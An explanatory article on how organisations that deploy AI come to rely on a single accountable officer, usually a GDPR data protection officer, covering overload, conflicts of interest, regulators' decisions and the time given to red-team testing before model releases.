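# Single points of accountability failure in organisations that deploy AI systems

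## What is a single point of accountability failure?

A single point of accountability failure exists when an organisation relies on one named person to keep its AI systems safe or lawful, and no other check operates if that person fails or leaves, or if a superior blocks them. It occurs mostly in deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own work, but also in some companies that build AI. The *accountable officer* is the person the organisation relies on, whatever their job title.

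Appointing one person has advantages. A regulator or a worried employee knows whom to contact, and the organisation has to pay for the expertise only once. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of information about identifiable people, also requires public bodies and many companies to appoint a data protection officer (DPO). In *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR, quoted research that put the number of organisations with a registered DPO at more than 700,000. Many AI systems process personal data, so the DPO is often the first person an organisation asks to handle AI.

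### Accountability, responsibility and authority

Mark Bovens (*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, 2007) defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens included possible consequences in the definition because without them the actor is only passing on information. The consequences can be legal, such as a fine, or informal, such as public disgrace that ends a career.

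Responsibility for a task is the duty to do a piece of work, such as testing a system or writing its risk assessment. Authority is the power to decide what happens and have other people comply. The most important kind here is *stop authority*, the recognised power to delay or halt an AI system without first getting someone else's consent.

Responsibility, authority and accountability can fall to different people. In an invented example, a city runs 40 AI tools. Most do routine work, such as transcribing meetings, sorting emails and predicting which streetlights will fail. One screens housing benefit claims and marks some as suspicious, and staff withhold payment on those until a caseworker has reviewed them. The city has one data protection officer, and when the council adopted an AI policy last year, it added AI to her job. An analyst in the benefits department tests the screening tool and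 so is responsible for that task. The head of benefits bought the tool and can switch it off, and so has authority over it. The data protection officer can neither test the tool nor switch it off, but her name is on the policy, and the council will call her in to explain if the tool wrongly flags several hundred families' claims and their rent money is held back.

In Bovens's wording, actors answer for their own conduct, mostly after the fact. An officer who only gives advice can reasonably be asked whether she requested the test results, spotted the problem and told the right people. But it is unfair for the organisation to make her answer for the outcome, which somebody else decided. She then has accountability without authority, and the person with the authority has less reason to worry about what the tool does.

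### What the engineering term adds

Engineers call a component a single point of failure if its breakdown stops the whole system because nothing else can take over its work. The only power supply in a server room is an example. The usual solution is redundancy, which means adding a second component that can do the same job and does not break for the same reason.

A duty held by one person is a worse single point of failure than a piece of equipment. When a power supply dies, the servers shut down and everybody notices. When an accountable officer fails, the AI tools keep running without the check she provided. Engineers say that such a safeguard *fails open*, like an electric lock that releases the door in a power cut. The officer may also still attend meetings and sign forms, so the check appears to be working. Unlike a power supply, which wears out by itself, an officer can fail because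 other people overload her with work or stop telling her things.

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose an officer misses one harmful system in five. A second reviewer who is just as good, and whose mistakes are independent of hers, would miss one in five of those, so together they would miss one in 25. If the second reviewer only reads her summary, or works for the same boss under the same deadline, their combined miss rate rises back towards one in five. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when several checks fail together because they share a boss, a budget or a source of information.

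One way to test whether an organisation has a single point of accountability failure is to ask who else would notice a bad AI system, and could act, if the officer responsible for it stayed silent. This is a better test than counting the people involved. In a firm that uses the three lines model, someone else should be able to do both, because the model divides duties among those who run an activity, those who oversee its risk, and independent auditors. Adding people can also create the problem of many hands, where so many have each contributed a little that nobody can hold any of them to account.

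### Who holds the role

Job titles are a poor guide to the powers people hold, so it helps to ask whether the person in each role advises on a system, approves it or can stop it.

The data protection officer advises and monitors. The GDPR gives the officer no power to approve a system or to halt one.

Governments have created newer posts with responsibility for AI. Australia's policy on the responsible use of AI in government, which took effect in September 2024, has each agency name one or more accountable officials, who answer for carrying out the policy. That duty does not by itself give them a veto over each system. American federal agencies have chief AI officers. Under the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum (M-25-21), these officers can waive a required safeguard for a particular high-impact system if they put their reasons in writing. Whether such an officer could halt a system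 over the objections of the department that runs it depends on the agency and on who backs the officer.

A red-team lead directs deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. The role is normally advisory, so the lead reports faults and someone else decides whether they are bad enough to delay the launch.

The safety lead of an AI company runs the research and testing meant to keep the company's models from doing harm. The powers of this role vary most, because they depend largely on the company's own rules. A safety lead may sit on a committee that approves releases or may only brief it, and the chief executive or the board usually makes the final decision. A safety lead can have a lot of influence, but management can take it away without formally changing the role.

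### What the GDPR gives the officer and leaves with the organisation

EU law specifies how duties are divided between the DPO and the organisation. Under the GDPR, the *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for obeying the regulation's basic principles, including lawfulness and fairness, and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. Article 24 requires the controller to put the necessary technical and organisational measures in place and keep them up to date. In the invented city, the controller is the city itself, and the head of benefits acts on its behalf.

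Under Articles 38 and 39, the controller must involve the officer, properly and in good time, in every issue that concerns personal data, and must provide the resources for the job. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The officer's tasks are to inform and advise the organisation, monitor its compliance, advise on impact assessments when asked, and act as the contact for the regulator. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, lists these as "at least" the officer's tasks, so an organisation can add others. None of the listed tasks gives the officer the power to approve or stop anything.

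An organisation cannot fill that gap by making the officer the decision-maker. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, explained why in *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025). An officer responsible for compliance would in effect decide the purposes and means of processing, and would then have a conflict of interests, because the officer's job is to monitor those decisions. The guidance applies the GDPR's counterpart, which covers only EU bodies, but its reasoning on conflicts draws on the EU Court of Justice's reading of the GDPR.

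The officer can object. The EDPS wants officers who disagree with a planned decision to be able to give a dissenting opinion to the people making it and, where appropriate, to inform the EDPS. The decision stands unless those people change their minds or an authority steps in. There is a good case for this design, because an officer who made the decisions would have nobody independent to check them. However, the safeguard works only if the people with authority listen.

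Liability rests with whoever holds the authority. Before the GDPR took effect, the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, stated in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016) that DPOs "are not personally responsible" when an organisation breaks the regulation. The controller or its contractor is responsible. A regulator that finds the city's screening tool unlawful will therefore pursue the city.

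### Why organisations still look to the officer

Many organisations give their data protection officer (DPO) duties that the law assigns to the organisation itself. In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated the position of DPOs, mostly by questionnaire, and received 17,490 replies. On the European Data Protection Board's averages of the national results, about a fifth of respondents made the DPO responsible for the lawfulness of processing. A similar share gave the DPO a part in decisions about processing, and roughly a third had the DPO draft or carry out impact assessments, which are the controller's job. Three of the authorities remarked that organisations were giving their own duties to DPOs.

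These figures are rough. Organisations supplied 15,108 of the replies and DPOs only 2,382, and an organisation has a reason to present itself well to its regulator, so the true shares might be higher. The true shares could also be lower because of differences between languages. The authorities ran the questionnaire in 24 languages, and Bovens points out that French, German, Spanish and several others have no exact equivalent of "accountability" as distinct from "responsibility". Some respondents who ticked "responsibility for the lawfulness" may have meant only that the DPO monitors it.

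The same confusion is probably one cause of the practice. Even the Article 29 Working Party, a few lines before it denied that DPOs are personally responsible, called the DPO "a cornerstone of accountability" and spoke of DPOs "facilitating or carrying out" impact assessments. A law firm's article on Mondaq describes the officer as the person "tasked with ensuring" an organisation's compliance, a duty that Article 24 places on the controller. A busy manager who reads that description will not conclude that they are responsible for compliance themselves.

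The officer is also the most visible person involved. Privacy notices give the DPO's contact details, data breach reports name the DPO or another contact, and the regulator's letters often reach the DPO first. Colleagues see one person who knows the law and deals with the authorities, and they understandably conclude that this person is handling the matter. In the invented city, the head of benefits might treat the officer's presence at a planning meeting as clearance, while the officer thinks she only offered comments. Neither of them has decided that the tool is lawful, and an adviser has become the only check without anyone planning it.

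### Overload, capture and sidelining

An accountable officer can fail while still in the post, in ways that call for different remedies.

*Overload* means the officer has more to review than time, staff or expertise allow. The visible signs are late or boilerplate assessments and a growing list of systems that nobody has reviewed. The officer in the invented city, who has 40 tools to review on top of her old duties, might not reach the benefits screener until its second year of use.

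*Capture* means that the officer's judgement comes to serve the people the officer should check, because of the officer's other duties, pay or reporting line (the chain of superiors who direct, assess and pay the officer). To outsiders, approval looks smooth because the officer raises few objections and signs off on projects the officer helped to build. This can happen without bribery or bad faith. If the city had asked its officer to help choose the screening tool, she would later be judging her own choice.

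*Sidelining* means that the officer judges soundly but the organisation does not consult them, overrules them without a record, or moves or dismisses them. Signs visible from outside include systems that go live before the officer's opinion arrives and warnings on file with no reply. The city's officer might advise against withholding payments automatically, then learn from a local newspaper that the department went ahead.

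Different failures can look the same from outside. If there is no assessment of the screening tool, the officer may never have got round to it, or nobody may have told her the tool existed. Checking whether the papers reached her would show which happened. One failure can also lead to another, as when an overloaded officer starts to rely on summaries written by the department under review.

These problems are not the norm for DPOs, at least by their own and their employers' account. In its press summary, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), the EDPB called the results of the 2023 exercise encouraging because most of the DPOs who replied felt that they had the means to do the job and that their organisations usually consulted them. It added that too many DPOs were not in that position.

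Losing the officer altogether is a different problem. Officers retire, fall ill and take better jobs, and the organisation can see that the post is empty but may still be slow to fill it. Some organisations in the 2023 exercise explained that they had no DPO because the last one had quit and they could not find a replacement. A deputy can provide continuity. The GDPR does not require one, but the EDPS recommends that EU institutions appoint one and insists that any stand-in have the same independence as the officer. A deputy helps much less against capture or sidelining, because the deputy usually answers to the same managers and sees the same papers. If the organisation pushed the officer out for an unwelcome judgement, or the officer resigned because nobody would act on it, the departure is a form of sidelining, and a new appointment does not fix the cause.

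## How does one officer become overloaded?

Organisations usually overload an officer unintentionally, by creating a post for a job of a certain size and then adding to the job. The largest body of evidence on how much time and help these officers have is the data protection authorities' 2023 survey of data protection officers (DPOs). It drew 17,490 replies from 61,962 recipients, a response rate of 28%.

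Each authority chose whom to ask. The Czech authority wrote to ministries and the Danish one to municipalities, while the Belgian and Spanish authorities, among others, contacted every DPO on their registers. The EDPB then averaged the national percentages, so a country with ten replies counts as much as one with 10,257.

### Hours, staff and training

In the median country, 46% of DPOs worked full time, and even a full-time DPO may spend much of the week on other work. When the authorities asked what share of working hours a full-time DPO could give to DPO tasks, 22% of the DPOs who replied chose the top band, more than 90%, and 32% chose a band of 30% or less. The most common second role was in the legal or compliance department. About a third of DPOs served several organisations at once, and several authorities worried that outside DPOs were taking on too many clients.

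Public bodies gave their data protection officers (DPOs) fewer resources than private firms did. Across the six authorities that questioned only public bodies, an average of 66% of respondents said the DPO had sufficient resources, compared with 91% across the four that questioned only private firms. Public-sector DPOs were also less likely to have a deputy (36% against 56%) or a budget (27% against 57%). This matters for AI because public bodies make decisions about benefits, school places and policing, and they have to appoint a DPO even if they can't afford a good one.

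DPOs also need time to develop their expertise. Most received 24 hours of training or less a year, and in the median country 4% received none. The most common single answer was more than 32 hours, given by about a quarter of respondents. The EDPB doubted that DPOs were getting enough training, since they now have to learn five new EU digital laws, including the AI Act, while keeping up with data protection law.

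Some of the DPO's legal tasks also went unassigned, and perhaps undone. Nearly all respondents (a median of 97%) had their DPO inform and advise the organisation, but only 70% had the DPO monitor its impact assessments, and in one country the figure was 31%. The EDPB could not tell how many of these gaps arose because the task had never come up. Still, monitoring impact assessments would bring a DPO closest to a risky AI system, and it was the least often assigned of the tasks listed.

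A DPO who is short of time needs to tell someone who can do something about it. The most common arrangement was for the DPO to report to top management once or twice a year, and 17% of respondents expected no such reporting. The EDPB noted that managers who don't hear about a DPO's problems are likely to give the DPO too few resources.

### The encouraging findings and the missing replies

Ten of the authorities considered their results positive or satisfactory overall, and four considered awareness and compliance low or insufficient. The Austrian authority found that all eleven banks it contacted took the role of data protection officer (DPO) very seriously. About half of DPOs had at least six years' experience in the role. No more than 4.4% of respondents in any country reported that an organisation had dismissed or penalised its DPO for doing the job.

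The replies do not come from a fair sample, though. About 35% of the organisations that the authorities contacted replied, and only 12% of the DPOs did. A DPO with no spare hours is probably less likely to fill in a long questionnaire, so the survey may have missed many overloaded DPOs. Phil Lee, a data protection adviser, pointed out to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) that the organisations that did reply knew a regulator could open an investigation based on their answers.

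Two patterns in the results suggest that this coloured the replies. Answers about compliance were more positive where authorities had questioned a small number of organisations under formal investigation than where they had run large anonymous surveys. DPOs also gave gloomier answers than organisations did:

| Answer | Replies from organisations | Replies from DPOs |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation follows the DPO's opinions "very well" | 61% | 47% |
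| The DPO always has enough information | 55% | 40% |
| The organisation consults the DPO on every data protection issue | 28% | 21% |
| The DPO's tasks are set out in writing | 86% | 71% |
| A full-time DPO can give the role over 90% of working hours | 35% | 22% |

Most authorities asked either organisations or DPOs, not both, so some of the gap may reflect differences between countries. I would still treat the organisations' figures as upper limits.

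The authorities also did not ask how large each organisation was or what kind of data it processed, so nobody can use the survey results to work out how many hours a DPO needs for a given workload.

### New duties without new hours

Since 2023, organisations have been adding AI to this job. *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, based on a survey for the IAPP (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024), found that 80% of privacy teams had taken on duties beyond privacy and that 69% of chief privacy officers had acquired responsibility for AI governance. It also found that organisations were responding with larger budgets and growing teams, which would have eased the load.

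More recent figures are less reassuring about staffing. ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in technology audit, security and privacy, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals worldwide. The median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. Some 43% of respondents called their privacy budget underfunded, and half expected it to fall in the next twelve months. The two associations draw on different memberships, and a change in who answered could explain part of the drop in team size that ISACA found. A team of five is still far better off than a lone officer in a city hall.

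Organisations tend to add AI work to existing processes. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025) described the common practice of adding questions about AI to existing privacy assessments. This sensibly avoids a second form, but the same person now has to judge more answers. The trade publication Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that, in the same IAPP survey, 37% of respondents lacked AI resources and 39% worked where expectations for AI were not clearly defined or followed up.

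Barclay Simpson (2026), a recruitment firm, observed that privacy professionals often received a pay rise when AI was added to their remit. Higher pay may persuade a good officer to stay, but it doesn't give them more time to do the work. In the firm's survey, 56% of employers of privacy and AI governance staff reported that shortages were affecting performance. A recruiter has an interest in reporting shortages, but ISACA's respondents described much the same thing.

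The EU AI Act adds legal work. Article 26 requires a deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance, keep its logs, report serious incidents, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The Act lists tools that public authorities use to judge entitlement to benefits as high-risk, so the invented city's benefits screener would probably qualify. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties beyond their original date of August 2026, but organisations have to prepare for them before they apply.

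The Act gives these duties to the deployer and does not name the DPO to carry them out. But the fundamental rights assessment overlaps with the data protection impact assessment, and the DPO is usually the only person in the organisation who has done one of those. Natalija Bitiukova, IKEA's DPO, told the IAPP that it was natural to see a DPO as a good candidate for such duties if the organisation defined them clearly and provided resources and training. The EDPB noted in 2023 that some DPOs were already taking on roles under the AI Act, and warned that this could worsen the shortage of resources and increase the risk of conflicts of interest.

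### The city officer's working year

The city's officer looks after 40 AI tools and can quickly run out of hours. Suppose each tool takes 25 hours a year to keep under review, which covers reading its test results, looking at complaints and checking whether the department has changed how it uses the tool. That comes to 1,000 hours. If the city also buys 12 new tools a year and each needs a first review of 50 hours, that adds 600 hours, for a total of 1,600.

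Kanthasamy and colleagues assume a 40-hour week, five weeks of leave, ten public holidays and three days of sickness, which gives a working year of 1,776 hours. Meetings, training and administration could easily take a tenth of those, leaving about 1,600. The AI tools alone therefore fill the officer's year, and she was already the city's data protection officer when she became responsible for them.

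The officer still has to do her old job. According to Kanthasamy and colleagues, government organisations handled an average of 500 to 700 privacy requests in 2023, such as people asking to see their data. At half an hour each, 600 requests take 300 hours, which brings her workload to 1,900 hours in a 1,600-hour working year. At two and a half hours each, they take 1,500 hours, and the city needs nearly two officers. Some of these requests are impact assessments, which may overlap with the tool reviews, but the overlap would have to be large to bring her workload within 1,600 hours.

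The hours per tool are invented, and the result depends on them. A city could also sort its tools by risk. If eight of the 40 tools get 25 hours and the rest get five, and if three of the new tools get 50 hours and the other nine get ten, the total falls from 1,600 hours to 600. This is probably the best thing an overloaded officer can do. The danger is that she has to decide which tools are risky before she has reviewed them, usually from the department's own description. The benefits department might describe its screening tool as software that "helps caseworkers prioritise files", and the tool would then get five hours.

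### Why the queue grows so fast

An officer does not have to be working beyond her hours for the delays to become serious. Suppose that she protects 600 hours a year for new tools. At 50 hours each, she can finish one review a month. Her load, which queueing theorists write as ρ, is the number of tools that arrive divided by the number she could review in the same time. In the simplest model of a queue with one server, the average wait before a review begins is

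wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × the average length of a review.

The formula comes from counting the tools ahead of a new one. In this model, the long-run probability that the officer has *n* tools, either waiting or under review, is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, so the average number is ρ/(1 − ρ). Each of those tools takes one average review time to clear.

At 80% load, the average wait is four review times, which for this officer means four months. At 95% load, it is nineteen months, almost five times the delay for less than a fifth more work. If the city really does buy 12 tools a year, the load is 100% and there is no stable average, because the backlog tends to keep growing. A timesheet would hardly help a manager tell these cases apart, because the officer would look busy in all of them.

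The model assumes that a single officer reviews tools in order of arrival, that tools arrive at random times, that review times vary widely (many are short and a few are very long), and that no department gives up waiting. If every review took the same time, the average waits would halve, to 2 months and 9.5 months. If departments all bought their tools in the last weeks of the budget year, the waits would be longer. Letting urgent tools jump the queue would delay the rest.

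The averages also describe a queue that has been running for a very long time. If an officer started with no backlog at 95% load, waits would build up over many years, while an officer who inherited a backlog would have long waits from the start. The nineteen-month figure is therefore not a forecast for a real city. The shape of the curve is more useful because it shows that an officer needs a good deal of slack to answer promptly, and a post that looks fully and efficiently used has none.

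In practice, departments give up waiting. The head of benefits will not leave a tool that the city has paid for unused for a year. Since the officer has no authority to stop its use, the head of benefits can switch the tool on and treat the review as something to be done later.

### When the signature replaces the review

The officer can keep the queue from growing by spending less time on each tool, which usually means someone else does the work. The benefits department fills in the assessment with help from the company that sold the tool, and the officer reads it in two hours and signs.

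In two hours, an officer can notice that a section of the form is blank, but can't discover that the vendor tested the tool on a different city's claims or that the reported error rate leaves out people who never appealed. Even if a full review catches four in five harmful tools and a two-hour reading catches one in five, the officer's signature doesn't show which kind of review took place.

Other people then rely on the signature. The head of benefits takes it as clearance, the city's lawyers put it in the file, and a councillor who asks about the tool is told that the data protection officer has reviewed it. Without the signature, each of them might have asked more questions. An overloaded officer who signs can therefore leave the city less protected than one who refuses, or who writes on the form that she spent two hours on the review and did not check the test data. That note takes a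 minute to write and lets everyone else know that the check has not yet happened.

AI may reduce the officer's workload. In ISACA's survey, 38% of privacy professionals planned to use AI for privacy tasks within a year, and the share with no such plans had fallen from 36% in 2024 to 26%. An AI system that reads a vendor's documents and tests the tool directly could substantially shorten a 50-hour review. But if it only summarised the department's form, the officer would be signing a summary of what others prepared, and the review would not have examined the tool itself.

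### What regulators have done about it

An organisation that gives its DPO too few resources can be fined up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In some EU countries, though, the authority cannot fine public bodies, where the survey showed the greatest shortage.

Cases about resources are rare among the decisions the EDPB listed. The Czech authority audited ministries and concluded that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs had breached its duties to involve its DPO and to provide resources. The Belgian authority decided a case in 2020 about how well an organisation supported its DPO. The Danish authority opened inquiries in 2019 into the resources and tasks of DPOs in certain municipalities and found nothing to correct. In the Netherlands, the DPO's position had mostly been an aggravating factor in fines for other breaches.

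The 2023 exercise led ten authorities to start, plan or continue formal investigations, and the Croatian authority opened 417 enforcement actions. The EDPB could not share the outcomes while those cases were open.

Many of the other decisions concerned organisations that had appointed no DPO, had not published the DPO's contact details, or had given the DPO a conflicting job. These failures are easier to prove than overload, because no rule fixes how many hours a DPO needs per system. To show a shortage, an authority has to reconstruct the workload and argue that it was too much. The EDPB has recommended that organisations analyse what their DPO needs and be "ready to show their work". According to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, the national authorities' advice includes a survey of the organisation's needs, an independent budget and a supporting team. If more organisations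 wrote such an analysis down, overload cases would be easier to bring, which may discourage organisations from doing so.

### Red teams and fixed release dates

A red-team lead who tests AI models before their release is also short of hours, but in a different way. The city can leave its tools in a queue, at least in theory, but once a company has announced a launch date, its red-team lead has to fit the testing into whatever time is left.

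Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into a single week, which dismayed some staff. A spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the process, that staff and outside testers now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. Testers of GPT-4 had been given six months, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

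OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That is a reasonable answer for faults testers already know how to look for, since a computer can run thousands of such tests overnight, but a weaker one for faults nobody has thought of yet. People find those by using a model for a while and following up on what seems odd, and a red-team lead with one week has to decide at the start which oddities to ignore.

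## How does an officer end up judging their own work?

Even an officer with plenty of time is a poor check on a system they chose, designed or run. This kind of capture often begins with a sensible staffing decision. Suppose the city's DPO knows more about data than anyone else on the staff, so the head of benefits asks her to join the project to buy the screening tool. She helps choose the vendor, decides which records the tool will use, and sets the score above which a claim counts as suspicious. Six months later she receives the tool's impact assessment and has to advise on whether those records and that cut-off are lawful and fair.

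The officer remembers the reasons for each choice and found them convincing at the time. If she objects now, she has to tell colleagues that months of work need redoing and that the mistake was partly hers. She was also supposed to review the project as an outsider, so the city loses the questions an outsider would ask.

Second posts are nonetheless common, and they have advantages. According to the AEPD's *Recomendaciones para fortalecer el cumplimiento de la normativa de protección de datos* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, full-time DPOs are still fairly rare in Spanish central government, and most combine the role with another senior post. The authority thought combining roles could give DPOs better knowledge of the organisation and easier access to its leaders, but it also advised ministries to assess the risk of a conflict of interest explicitly.

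### The test in X-FAB Dresden

Article 38(6) of the GDPR allows a data protection officer to have other duties, but the organisation must ensure that they "do not result in a conflict of interests". The regulation does not define such a conflict. The EU Court of Justice defined it in February 2023, in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC*.

FC worked for the German company X-FAB and chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. In 2015 X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries each appointed him as their data protection officer (DPO), so that data protection would be uniform across the group. In December 2017 they removed him at the request of the data protection authority in the state of Thuringia. FC sued to keep the post at X-FAB, which argued that nobody could be both works council chair and DPO. Two German courts sided with FC, and the Federal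 Labour Court then asked the EU court what counts as a conflict of interest.

The Court started from the wording, which plainly permits other duties, so holding a second post is not in itself a conflict. But the rules aim to keep the DPO functionally independent, so an organisation may not assign duties that could impair the DPO's work. That work includes monitoring the organisation's compliance with data protection law, so the DPO must review independently why and how it processes data. A DPO therefore cannot hold duties that would result in "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data", which the GDPR calls the purposes and means of processing and leaves to the controller. Whether a particular post creates a conflict depends on the circumstances, above all the organisation's structure and internal policies. The Court left that judgement, including the one about FC,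 to the national court.

Matheson's *Two Hats, Many Clashes*, a law firm's commentary on the ruling, traced the test to earlier guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party. Those guidelines gave chief executives and heads of marketing, human resources and IT as examples of posts likely to create a conflict of interest.

A DPO may argue hard for a different cut-off score, but if she sets the score, she has taken over part of the controller's job. Advice can become a decision in practice, because a project team with no other expert may adopt whatever she proposes. Spain's National High Court held in March 2026 that even indirect participation in such decisions creates a conflict, according to *DPD and RSII* (2026), a briefing by the Spanish law firm ECIJA. The functions attached to a post can be enough to create a conflict, so an organisation cannot defend the arrangement by showing that its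 DPO exercised them with restraint.

A conflict of interests also weakens a DPO's job security. The CJEU accepted that Germany may protect DPOs from dismissal without just cause, unless that protection would keep a DPO with such a conflict in the post.

### What authorities have objected to

In the plainest cases, the head of an organisation was also its data protection officer (DPO). In 2021, an Austrian company that ran a Covid-19 testing laboratory and had about 200 employees on average appointed its managing director as its DPO. According to Mondaq's *Austrian company fined for appointing MD as DPO*, the data protection authority fined the company for failing to ensure that his other duties would not create a conflict of interest.

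The Polish medical company Specer appointed its chairman as its data protection officer (DPO). According to the EDPB's *Polish SA*, a summary of the September 2025 decision, this came to light in 2023, when the company reported that it had given a patient someone else's documents and named the chairman as DPO in the notification. Specer knew that a DPO had to be independent of management, but argued that its chairman had no conflict of interest because he was bound by medical confidentiality and protecting patients' records was already one of his most important duties.

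That argument has some force, since a medical chairman and a DPO both want records kept secret. But their interests may differ when secrecy costs money or when the company has to report its own mistake. The authority rejected the argument because a conflict exists where there is reason to fear that circumstances could affect someone's impartiality, and it held that a chairman could not perform a DPO's duties impartially.

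The Lumus Foundation, a Polish charity that provides free legal aid, had a data protection officer (DPO) who was a board member and later became chairman. The foundation sent local governments documents containing the personal data of 29 people, including details of some clients' health and legal circumstances. It then told the UODO, Poland's data protection authority, that its own analysis had found no conflict of interest, since the bodies that gave it grants largely dictated how it handled data. The UODO objected that someone in charge of an organisation cannot supervise themselves, according to its *Fines imposed on the Lumus Foundation* (2026). It also found that the DPO had approved the analysis, and took this as confirmation of the conflict.

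In Berlin the conflict was less visible, because the DPO monitored data protection at one company in a retail group and ran two others. Those two handled customer service and orders for the first company and processed personal data on its behalf, so checking its compliance meant checking the companies he ran. The Berlin DPA's *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (2022) records that the authority warned the first company in 2021 and found the same man in the post when it inspected again in 2022.

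The Provincial Council of Huesca in Spain put its DPO in charge of its internal whistleblowing system, a second job that can look compatible with the first because both call for discretion and independence. ECIJA's *Incompatibilities and conflict of interest between the DPD and the RSII* (2026) explains why the authority objected. Running the system meant deciding how to handle each report and the data in it, and when to pass it on, and the DPO would then have to monitor her own decisions. The authority looked at what she did and gave little weight to her title or her formal right to report to top management.

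The Huesca DPO had raised the possible conflict herself. The council asked the authority for its view but kept her in both posts while it waited. In February 2025 the authority answered that she could not hold both, and in December 2025 it found that the council had broken Article 38. It held that the organisation, not the DPO, has to show beforehand that a second job creates no conflict of interest. Huesca had not done this and had no safeguards, such as a rule that the DPO must abstain from matters she had handled.

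Defending the organisation can also conflict with advising it. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of further violence against women who have reported abuse. PwC's *Nuevo pronunciamiento de la AEPD* (2024) describes how a DPO presented the interior ministry's defence to the data protection authority (AEPD) in proceedings about VioGén. A DPO who has argued that a system is lawful would find it hard to advise the ministry later that it is not. The AEPD ordered measures to protect the DPO's independence. The State Secretariat for Security, part of the ministry, appealed on the ground that a different office was the controller, and the AEPD replied that the official register was clear on the point. If senior officials disagree about who is responsible for a system, people can easily mistake the DPO who defends it for its owner.

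| Decision | The DPO's other role | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 2022 | Managing director of two service companies in the group | €525,000 |
| Austria | Managing director | €5,000 |
| Poland (Specer), 2025 | Chairman | €2,700 |
| Poland (Lumus), 2026 | Board member, then chairman | PLN 22,920 (over €5,000) for three infringements together |
| Spain (Huesca), 2025 | Head of the whistleblowing system | Finding of infringement |

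The Berlin fine was almost 200 times the Specer fine, mainly because of the company's size and conduct. The Berlin DPA considered that the group had a turnover of hundreds of millions of euros and that the company had deliberately kept its DPO in the post for almost a year after the warning. It reduced the fine because the company cooperated and ended the conflict during the proceedings. The maximum was probably between €10 million and €20 million, so the fine was roughly 3% to 5% of it. The company could still contest the fine when the authority announced it.

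A small organisation may find it cheaper to risk such fines than to appoint a separate DPO, at least until an authority finds out. Authorities seem to find out mostly by accident. Specer's conflict surfaced in a form about misdirected documents, and the Polish authority found Lumus through local governments' complaints about the excess data.

### Why authorities punish the arrangement

None of these decisions established that a DPO approved something harmful because of their second job. The closest case is Lumus, where the foundation decided that its disclosure was unlikely to put anyone at risk and did not report it within the 72-hour limit. UODO found that the foundation had judged the risk from its own perspective instead of its clients'. One would expect this mistake when the chairman is also the DPO, but UODO did not claim that the dual role caused it, and organisations with independent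 DPOs make it too.

Authorities have a good reason to focus on the arrangement, which is that a DPO's record rarely reveals capture. Suppose that one new tool in ten is harmful. An independent officer objects to four in five of the harmful tools and, out of caution, to one in ten of the harmless ones. She therefore objects to

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% of tools.

If an independent officer reviews 12 tools a year and has an 83% chance of approving each one, the chance that she approves them all is 0.83¹², or about 11%. An officer who approves every tool because she chose them all would have the same record, so an inspector could not tell the two apart. After two years, the independent officer's chance of having approved everything falls to about 1%. An unbroken run of approvals would then be suspicious, but only if the inspector knew how many tools were harmful, and some harms take years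 to appear.

A structural rule also catches organisations whose DPO judged well, and it doesn't measure harm. Specer's chairman, for example, may have been more careful with medical records than a hired lawyer would have been. The cases are therefore good evidence that organisations give DPOs conflicting jobs, but weak evidence of how often those jobs change a DPO's judgement.

### Reporting lines, pay and shares

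An officer without a second job can still be captured. Suppose the city's officer had no part in buying the screening tool, but the head of benefits wrote her annual appraisal and decided her bonus. She would pass the X-FAB test because she decides nothing about the tool, but over time she would learn which opinions were welcome. A safety team that reports to the head of research at an AI company can be in the same position.

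In the most detailed public case, Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, fined the telecoms company Telenor ASA NOK 4 million (about €334,000) in March 2025. Ravia and Hammer (2025) reported in *Norway’s Privacy Regulator Issues Fine for Organizational GDPR Breaches* that anonymous tips prompted the investigation. Eva Jarbekk, a lawyer in Oslo, described the investigation's findings.

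Telenor's data protection officer (DPO) split his post equally between that role and work as an associate lawyer in the legal department. His job description separated the two roles with a blank line in a spreadsheet, which Datatilsynet considered insufficient. Datatilsynet also doubted whether an associate lawyer could be independent at all, because associates depend on a supervising lawyer and may want that lawyer's support to qualify, but it did not decide the point.

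The reporting line was even weaker, because the job description had the DPO reporting to senior management but there was no routine for doing so. He would have had to bypass his superiors on his own initiative. Digital Policy Alert's *Norway* put the period without a direct line at about a year. The DPO also had no budget, so his line manager decided on each expense as it came up. Datatilsynet thought this weakened him, because a manager does not have a DPO's duty to put data protection first.

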